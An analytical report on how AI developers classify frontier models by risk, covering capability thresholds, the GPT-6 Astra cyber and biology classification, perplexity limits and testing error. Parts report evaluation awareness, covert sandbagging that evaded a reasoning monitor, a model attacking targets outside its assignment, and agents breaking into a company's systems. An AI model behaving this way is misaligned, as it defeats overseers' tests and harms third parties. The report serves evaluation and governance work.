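The memo suggests four tiers as an illustration: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. The tier depends on both the likelihood and the severity of the harm. For example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but both might be unacceptable if the chances rose to 95% and 5% respectively. The number of tiers and their cut-offs would depend on how much risk society is willing to accept, which researchers could study by surveying the people affected.

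Some precautions could move a system into a lower tier, unlike on a pure capability scale, where precautions don't change a model's class. If no precaution reduced the risk to an acceptable level, the developer should not deploy the system.

Common tiers would also make it possible to add up risks across companies. Suppose ten developers each accept a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. The public is exposed to this combined risk even if each company considers its own share reasonable.

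Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity a promising place to start because it already has methods for managing risk and systems for reporting attacks. They also expect AI to exploit easy flaws in weak systems before it can break into strong ones, so small harms should give some warning of large ones.

The warning may be short, however. OpenAI reports that one of its models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics soon after an upgrade, and a similar jump in hacking ability would leave little time to learn from minor attacks. The Oxford memo also leaves the cut-offs for later, and these are likely to be the most contentious part.

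### The developers' definitions

OpenAI's cut-offs describe capabilities. The definitions in version 2 of its framework are, in slightly simplified form:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, completes the full process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
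| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
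| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

Most of these definitions depend on words such as "meaningful", "reasonably hardened" and "many", which two careful assessors could easily read differently. The Critical class for self-improvement has a numerical threshold, but it is relative to the pace of OpenAI's own research in 2024, which only OpenAI knows in detail.

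OpenAI's figures for severe harm, thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, don't seem to determine where its cut-offs lie. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a far lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Yet the top two of that framework's three tiers for cyber and biological risks use almost the same wording as High and Critical. If OpenAI had calculated its cut-offs from the amount of harm, the lower bar should have moved them.

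The second scale also has tiers for harms that the Preparedness Framework leaves out or treats as research topics. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may handle it better than testing beforehand. Most of its tiers for loss of control are exploratory too.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. A model crosses the policy's CB-1 threshold if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers significant help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, for example when the help goes to a moderately resourced team with expert support.

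Anthropic's CB-1 is fairly close to OpenAI's High class for biology. CB-2 and Critical differ more, because Anthropic's definition of CB-2 includes the scale of the disaster, while OpenAI's Critical class also includes a model that can make an already regulated biological threat without human help.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This definition combines capability with estimated risk.

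Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a joint framework in July 2025 that goes further towards a risk map. It has a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine deployment with monitoring, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and those in the red zone should have their development or deployment suspended. Assessors consider where the model will operate and who might cause harm, as well as what the model can do.

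### The same cyber capability on each scale

Consider a model that finds unknown flaws in several widely used web servers and writes working attacks on them without human help. It cannot do the same for operating systems or industrial equipment, and once an attack is inside a network, a person has to direct it. The scales would probably treat it as follows:

| Scale | Class | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
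| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High | The model automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, but only in one kind of system |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Tier 2 of 3 | Much the same, plus whether small organisations gain substantially from the model |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | At or below the cyber level | Whether the help adds severe expected harm |
| Anthropic's February 2026 policy | None | The policy has no separate cyber threshold |
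| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Depends on the setting | The environment, the attackers and the capability together |
| Oxford tiers | Depends on an estimate | The likelihood and severity of harm |

OpenAI's classification is also uncertain. Hospitals, banks and government departments rely on web servers, so an assessor could argue that the model already reaches "many" critical systems and belongs in the Critical class.

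If a later version could also attack operating systems and industrial equipment and direct the whole operation itself, OpenAI would move it up to Critical, or Tier 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has only one cyber level, so if the earlier model had already reached it, the later one would stay in the same class despite being much more capable.

Better defences would also affect the model's rating differently on each scale. If every operator started installing fixes within a day, the model might drop to a lower Oxford tier or below Google DeepMind's level, but it would probably keep its OpenAI class.

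OpenAI uses "Critical" for the higher of its two classes, whereas Google DeepMind uses the word for all its capability thresholds, so a headline about a model reaching a "critical" level could mean quite different things. To convert one company's classes into another's, a regulator would need the underlying test results and each company's assumptions about attackers and targets, not just a simple table.

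### Severity scales for incidents

These classes also differ from severity scales, which classify events after they happen. Besides hazard maps, seismologists use the Mercalli scale, which grades a particular earthquake by what people felt and what it damaged. The Chernobyl accident is rated 7, the highest level, on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, but that rating doesn't measure the danger from any other reactor.

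OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a separate plan for AI incidents. Staff decide whether an event is a safety incident and how severe it is, then look for the cause and check whether the law requires a report. A model below the High class could contribute to several deaths if a hospital relied on it for a task it did badly, while a model in the Critical class may never have harmed anyone.

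Past incidents can help correct a risk class. Caputo and colleagues describe real cyberattacks as "practical evaluations" of AI, because they show what people can do with it outside a laboratory. But a lack of incidents is weak evidence that a new model is safe, especially when the feared harm is rare.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as another basis for shared thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November. *People must remain in control of the future*, a broader OpenAI proposal from 30 November, recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

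A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. To measure perplexity, researchers take text that the model has not trained on and look up the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the log-perplexity is about 0.92. Perplexity is e raised to 0.92, or about 2.5, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions.

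Pachocki reports log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models below 0.8 developed what he calls transformative capabilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and the jump in mathematics came at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability (the geometric mean) that models gave the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

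He expects more new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. This uncertainty is the best argument for the proposal, because capability tests can only find dangers that somebody thought to test for. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone exceeds it. One candidate for that requirement is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The 30 November proposal also says the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor models.

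OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want shared limits. It says it paused work on its most capable models in September without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute because it reflects improvements in algorithms, but it misses most of what developers do after the initial training. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases its capabilities without reducing its perplexity. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the two as nearly equal.

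Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 90, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 90. Their log-perplexities, or average losses per token, will be 0.90 and 1.00. Researchers can fix this by dividing by characters instead of tokens, but differences in training data would remain. OpenAI measured its published scores on its own internal code, which other companies cannot use for testing. A shared standard would need new texts that no developer had trained on, and an independent party to keep them secret.

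Equal steps in perplexity may not mean equal steps in ability either. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is random, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If that score is 0.60, moving from 0.70 to 0.68 closes a fifth of the remaining gap, but if it is 0.30, the same move closes only a twentieth. Pachocki expects small gains near the lowest possible score to bring larger increases in intelligence, which would make it especially important where a limit is set in that range, where it is also hardest to choose one.

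PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports further doubts from competitors. Researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief says scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable.

Perplexity also doesn't show which danger a model poses. A model that scores 0.70 could have improved sharply in biology, in hacking, or in something harmless. Perplexity would therefore work better as a trigger for closer testing than as a basis for risk classes, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend for compute. A trigger would still need a numerical limit, and Pachocki has so far proposed neither a first limit nor a date for agreeing on one.

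## How a model is placed in a class

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September it said Astra had reached the Critical class. The 25 days in between are a fairly good example of how a developer classifies a model: it chooses tests, tries to get the model's best performance, compares the results with a threshold, allows for error, decides, and publishes. Nearly every step requires judgement, and for now developers make most of these judgements themselves.

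### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

The first announcement was based on a few days of testing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached its conclusion the night before, from the latest results and expert assessments. It did not claim that Astra had crossed the threshold.

On 18 August OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary, but because of this provisional class it already required its strictest security for work involving Astra and monitored all of the model's work with tools. If it had waited for a firm finding, its staff would have handled a possibly Critical model under weaker controls during those weeks.

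OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the final class and summarised the evidence. The system card, which reports the model's test results in detail, followed two days later.

By contrast, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, without establishing that it had crossed the threshold. This fits the policy in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* of planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. The policy reverses the usual burden of proof, because a model is placed in the higher class unless there is evidence that it doesn't belong there.

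That rule is sensible when testing is weak, but it makes the class harder to interpret, because "High" can mean either that a model did something alarming or only that nobody could show it was unable to. An insurer or regulator would want to know which reason applied.

### Choosing the tests

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the two cyber tests the company had used to assess the High class had become saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the results to distinguish between them. For Astra, OpenAI replaced them with four public tests and two internal ones, and added expert-led trials and outside testing by Irregular, a security company.

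The results below compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model in the High class. Irregular ran the last two tests.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software of the kind that helps to contain AI models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
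| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks with many steps (solved at least once) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 flaws published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, and it found two previously unreported flaws while working on the set.

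The evidence closest to the threshold came from OpenAI's own security experts, who had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, though the experts then found that the version it attacked lacked some of the normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating system, it found a way to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

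OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and two products are hardly many. Irregular's results are also mixed. Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular did not see it successfully attack a fully hardened target or solve any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI gives numerical pass marks for its biology tests, but it assigns the cyber class by judging mixed results like these as a whole, so another assessor could reasonably have rated Astra High rather than Critical.

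OpenAI still seems right to have chosen the higher class. Its experts watched the model break two hardened products, and Irregular's failure to get the same result on other targets doesn't disprove that.

### Why a test result is a lower bound

A model that fails a test may still be able to do the task under other conditions. OpenAI therefore calls its evaluations a lower bound on what a model can do, and says that better prompting, further training, longer runs or different supporting software could reveal more. In the browser trial, the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after 24 hours.

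Safety training can also hide a model's ability. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and automatic grading counts a refusal as a wrong answer. OpenAI therefore reports a second score for each of its main biology tests, with refusals counted as correct. The thresholds are based on the performance of human experts.

| Biology test for the High class | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
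|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

The tacit knowledge test covers things people usually learn only by working in a laboratory. On this test, the adjustment moves Astra from well below the threshold to well above it. The test has 60 questions, so Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method, Astra would get 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. A model closer to the threshold could fall into a different class depending on the method.

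Some errors, such as memorised answers and faulty marking, push scores up instead of down. OpenAI found that the public marking program for one of its cyber tests, SEC-Bench Pro, could not reliably identify which flaw an attack had used, so it added a second check. A tester can therefore safely call a score a "lower bound" only after ruling out such errors.

### Showing that a model is below a threshold

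Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at CB-1 but not CB-2, the lower and higher of its classes for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI similarly treated Astra as High but not Critical in biology. Strong test results are enough to show that a model has crossed the lower threshold. It is harder to show that the model remains below the upper one, because the developer has to rely on the model's failures, which may only mean that the test was poor.

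For the Critical biology class, OpenAI used four tests of whether a model can predict the results of experiments on proteins and viruses. The tests measure the dangerous ability only indirectly, since one concerns an ordinary human protein and another a virus that infects only bacteria. Astra fell below all four thresholds, mostly by a wide margin. It came closest when predicting how well altered virus shells package, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Its predecessor's score was almost exactly the same. OpenAI says most of these thresholds were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

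It also retired two older tests. In one, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred that there was exactly one from a setting in the test software that had "single_true" in its name.

Developers can avoid some of this work by comparing a new model with one they have already classified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 places that model below the threshold for automated AI research because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. OpenAI skipped the Critical-level biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra, because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level test.

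Classifying a model by comparing its test results with those of a model already classified is reasonable when the new model is clearly weaker. However, any mistake about the first model carries over to the second, and a model that does worse on every test could still be better at something the tests leave out.

### When the tests run out of hard tasks

A perfect score shows that a model can do the hardest task in the test, but not how much more it can do or whether its successor is better. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest level of reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. Two of the four tests for High in biology are also at or near saturation, and OpenAI is considering retiring them.

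Saturation is most harmful when a developer wants to show that a model does not belong in a class. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical commentary on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the model sped up one task by a factor of 427, when the threshold for that task was 100. Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out the next class for autonomy, so it relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 of its own staff. Staff who use a model every day know a lot about it, but 16 is a small sample, and employees have an interest in the result.

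OpenAI has responded by testing models on material that no model can have seen, such as unpublished laboratory data and undiscovered software flaws. Real software will supply hard tasks for a long time, but these tests are expensive and hard for outsiders to repeat. For example, once the browser's maker fixes the flaws that Astra found, a second laboratory can't run the same trial on the current version.

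### From a test score to a real danger

OpenAI's High class for biology covers models that could help novices. OpenAI hypothesises that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, and it tests models on written questions about that skill. It then has to assume that a model that answers well would also help a novice do the laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues tested this assumption in a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, some of whom could use AI models from mid-2025. On the main endpoint, 5.2% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The groups were about equal in size, so this was roughly four people compared with five.

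The trial showed no sign that the models helped on this endpoint, but so few people succeeded in either group that it can't rule out a substantial effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the group without AI to 6 points in favour of the group with it. At the upper end, AI would nearly double a novice's chance of success. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

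A model's high score on a written test might not turn into practical help for a beginner, who has to know what to ask, notice when something has gone wrong, describe it accurately and then carry out the advice by hand. The test skips all of this and gives the model a clear account of the problem.

Test scores therefore tend to understate what a model can do, but may overstate what a person can do with it. The trial is evidence only of the overstatement, and only for models much weaker than Astra. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies could change its view that Astra belongs in the High class. Until someone runs such a study with current models, placing Astra in that class is defensible as a precaution, but not as a measurement of danger.

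Placing a model in a class requires less inference in cybersecurity. Astra broke into a browser itself, and such an attack either works or doesn't. OpenAI's evidence for its Critical cyber class is therefore more direct than its evidence for the High biology class, even though Critical is the more serious class.

### Models that notice the test

Researchers worry that AI models that can tell when they are being tested may behave better during tests, which would make the results a poor guide to how they behave otherwise.

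Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high level of reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for an older OpenAI model. At the maximum level, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model being aligned.

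These rates only count awareness that the model puts into words. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated the problem in a later model too. It adds that most of the automated evaluators came from the same family as the model being tested, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

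Test awareness weakens evidence most in tests of behaviour, such as whether a model respects limits on what it may attack. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave worse elsewhere. Test awareness can also make bad behaviour hard to interpret. In simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. It also often considered that the setting might be fake, and the institute couldn't tell how far this explained the attacks.

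A test of capability is more robust, because a model can't fake a working attack on a browser. But it could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

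Astra was following instructions, so this experiment doesn't show that it would sandbag unprompted. But OpenAI says it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. This is another reason to treat a low score as weak evidence of safety, especially when the developer is using the score to keep a model out of a higher class.

### Allowing for error

In an invented example, 20 of every 100 new models are "dangerous", which means only that they are above some threshold. A developer can choose between two tests, one of which flags models more readily than the other.

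| | Stricter about flagging | Readier to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 80% | 95% |
| Other models wrongly flagged | 10% | 30% |
| Dangerous models missed, out of 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Other models wrongly flagged, out of 80 | 8 | 24 |
| Total models that pass | 76 | 57 |
| Chance that a passing model is dangerous | 5.3% | 1.8% |

The last row is the number of dangerous models missed divided by the number that pass. In general, if p is the share of models above the threshold, s the share of those that the test catches, and f the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, then:

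chance that a passing model is dangerous = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Passing a test becomes weaker evidence that a model is safe as models improve. If half of all new models were above the threshold, the chance that a passing model was dangerous would rise to 18% with the first test and about 7% with the second, even though neither test had changed. Developers should therefore require stronger evidence for each new generation before keeping a model in a lower class.

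The second test catches three more dangerous models and wrongly flags 16 more harmless ones. It is the better choice if missing a dangerous model is more than about five times as bad as flagging a harmless one. OpenAI's framework is about harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, so the ratio could easily be much higher, though a missed model will not necessarily cause such a disaster.

A false alarm means delays, extra safeguards and lost sales for the developer, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a miss. Left alone, a developer therefore has a reason to prefer the first test. False alarms also affect customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the model's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

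The choice therefore shouldn't belong to the developer alone. Ziosi and colleagues follow established standards in separating risk analysis, which estimates likelihood and consequences, from risk evaluation, which includes judging whether a risk is acceptable. Developers and testers are best placed to estimate the error rates, but someone answerable to the public should decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid a miss. Until a regulator decides this, a developer could at least publish the trade-off it has chosen so that others can object.

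Testing in two stages eases the conflict between catching dangerous models and avoiding false alarms. Suppose the developer first uses the test that flags models more readily, and it flags 43, of which 19 are dangerous. A slower second test then catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others. About 18 dangerous models and two harmless ones would be placed in the higher class. This is a better result than either test could produce alone. OpenAI classified Astra in a broadly similar way, assigning a quick provisional class in August and a firmer one in September.

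The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both tests rely on the same prompts, or if the model deliberately underperforms on both, the second test will add much less information. The real error rates are also unknown, since nobody has an independent record of which past models were above a threshold.

### Who decides and who checks

OpenAI determined Astra's class. Its Safety Advisory Group advised on whether the model's safeguards were sufficient for release, and the company's leadership decided. Both worked from an internal report, and OpenAI published a summary of it that left out details that might help attackers.

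A company that classifies its own model has a conflict of interest. A higher class means more expensive safeguards and possibly a later release, so the company has a reason to find that its model falls just short of it. It can reach that result without falsifying anything, for instance by ending a trial early or by counting refusals in the way that favors a lower class. The company also has a weaker incentive to classify the model higher, because a high class is also an advertisement for the model's capabilities.

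OpenAI put Astra in the highest class when its evidence would have allowed a lower one, which counts somewhat against the most cynical view of voluntary classification. But it made that choice under unusual scrutiny, soon after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. We can infer little from this one decision about what a developer would do under less scrutiny.

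Outsiders also have trouble checking a decision to place a model in a lower class. OpenAI found that Astra was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on a test using 41 real bugs, on which Astra scored 78% (32 of 41). The bugs come from OpenAI's internal research experiments, so nobody outside the company can rerun the test or judge whether the threshold is in the right place.

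The case for letting developers classify their own models is that they have the access needed to test them and can act quickly. OpenAI could test versions of Astra without the usual refusals, read the model's reasoning and run up to 64 copies of it as assistants in a single trial. It could also impose controls during development, before anyone outside the company had the model. Apollo had three days with a near-final version and could read its reasoning on only two of them, while the browser attack alone took 41 hours.

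Other outside evaluators also worked under limits. The UK AI Security Institute, which has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, tested Astra's behaviour and how easily people could monitor it, but did not have time to finish its monitoring tests on longer tasks. SecureBio had better access for its biology tests, including a version of the model without refusals. Irregular tested cyber capability. The findings OpenAI reports from these three evaluators do not include a judgment on which class Astra belongs in.

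Outside groups also contribute to Anthropic's classifications. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 credits CAIS with contributing to a CB-1 test called VCT. SecureBio ran the same test on Astra. Shared tests let a third party compare models from different companies, even when the companies' classes don't match.

To check a model's classification independently, outsiders need to know how the model was tested as well as how it scored. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that evaluators disclose which system they tested, which tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they used and how they validated the results. A reader could then see whether a low score came from a weak model or a short test. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will develop criteria for third parties to check whether developers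 conform to standards. Such a check could confirm that a company followed its procedure, but the procedure might still put a model in the wrong class.

A better arrangement would let the developer classify a model quickly but not give it the final say. The developer would set a provisional class as soon as it had grounds for suspicion, as OpenAI did on 7 August, and apply the matching precautions at once. An outside evaluator would then get the same versions of the model, the same tools and enough time for the longest trials, and would publish its own classification without needing the developer's approval. If the two disagreed, the higher class would apply until further tests resolved the disagreement. Developers would lose some time on models that turned out to be harmless, and evaluators would need funding from a source other than the companies they check.

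## How AI risk differs from a fixed natural hazard

A geologist who maps a fault can expect it to be in the same place, and about as dangerous, when the map is next updated. Frontier AI differs in six ways that matter for classification. The hazard is growing, and there is almost no record of losses. The developers being classified create the hazard and can change it. Attackers adapt to defences. A model has no fixed location, and people can copy it. Publishing a model's class can also change how people behave.

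### A hazard that grows

A return period makes sense only if disasters happen at a steady rate. Suppose some kind of AI-enabled disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. If that chance never changes, the formula used for earthquakes gives about a 5% chance of at least one disaster in five years.

Now suppose the rate starts at 1% and doubles every year, so that after t years it is 0.01 × 2ᵗ. Adding this up over five years gives 0.01 × (2⁵ − 1)/ln 2, or about 0.45 expected disasters, compared with 0.05 at the steady rate. The chance of at least one is:

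P = 1 − exp(−0.01 × (2⁵ − 1)/ln 2) ≈ 36%

The doubling is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the yearly rate of AI disasters or how fast it is rising. Other assumptions about growth give very different answers:

| Yearly rate, starting at 1% | Chance of at least one disaster in five years |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 4.9% |
| Doubles every two years | 12.6% |
| Doubles every year | 36% |
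| Doubles every six months | More than 99.9% |

If the starting rate were 0.5% and doubled every year, the chance would be 20%. In this example, a twofold error in the speed of growth matters more than a twofold error in today's risk.

An event with a 1% chance of happening in a year would be mapped as a hundred-year event. If that rate then doubles every year, the chance of at least one such event reaches 63% in about six years instead of a century. No real rate could keep doubling for long, because defenders respond, but a few years of doubling is enough to make the map badly wrong. A risk class based on probability therefore needs a date and a stated assumption about growth.

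Counts of past incidents don't establish how fast the hazard is growing. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study of four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits by Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen. Reported cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, doubling every 1.4 to 2.7 years. Eling cautions that the growth partly reflects wider use of AI and changes in reporting, and warns against reading the figures as actuarial estimates of loss.

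### How quickly a class goes stale

The evidence on capabilities is better, though it conflicts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times. If a developer had spaced its risk classes a year of progress apart, models would now move from one to the next in about six months.

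Estimates of the speed-up also went out of date quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that a system card from six weeks earlier had put it at 1.5 times or more. A later card put it at about 1.7, and METR's analysis gave 1.9 on the same kind of index, mainly because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR also thought that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research.

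Predictions about AI's cyberattack skills have also become outdated. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In April 2026, two models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such measurements exaggerate progress because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He reports that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. This is a fair objection to using benchmark trends to predict when a model will automate research, but it has less force for hacking, where a working attack on real software is itself the real task. METR has also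 found measurement itself more difficult (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Another way to estimate how long a risk class stays valid is to measure how long a dangerous ability stays behind a developer's controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it privately, whereas people can use a closed model only through its developer. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in most of 2025.

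The institute compared GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High in its risk classification since February, with GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released by June 2026. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the institute's short cyber tasks. OpenAI could still monitor its own customers, but that no longer kept the ability away from everyone else.

Other estimates of the gap are similar:

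- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a cyber index on which GLM-5.3, a later model, leads the open ones.
- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, puts the general gap at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on 3 December the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and another, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

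On this evidence, a cyber risk class that depends on controlling access probably stays accurate for about three to seven months. That estimate could be too short for small criminal groups, because few people who download the largest open models have the hardware to run them. Mozilla's suggested setup for one of these models needs at least 64 specialised chips. The estimate could also be too long, because the institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. The institute says its findings don't apply to other capabilities, so a biology risk class might last longer or shorter.

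When an open model catches up with an older closed model, the risk to the public rises, but the closed model adds less risk because attackers no longer need it. A classification that gives each model only one number can't show both changes.

### Almost no record of losses

Modellers of AI disasters have hardly any past events to work from, whereas seismologists can estimate the rate of large earthquakes from thousands of small ones. Storm and flood modellers have less data than seismologists, but they vary a few hundred historical events to create tens of thousands of simulated ones, as Gao (2026) describes in *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence*.

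A few years without a disaster are weak evidence that disasters are rare. If disasters happened once a year on average, the chance of getting through three years without one would be exp(−3), or 5%, so three such years are only just enough to make that rate implausible. Ruling out a rate of 1% a year with the same confidence would take 300 years without a disaster, and the rate would have to have stayed the same throughout.

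*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who work only from the record leave out the last two groups, which for frontier AI probably contain most of the danger. A risk class based on scenarios can cover the imagined events, but it still needs some allowance for the unimagined ones, and the size of that allowance will be a matter of judgement.

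### Developers and attackers can both change the hazard

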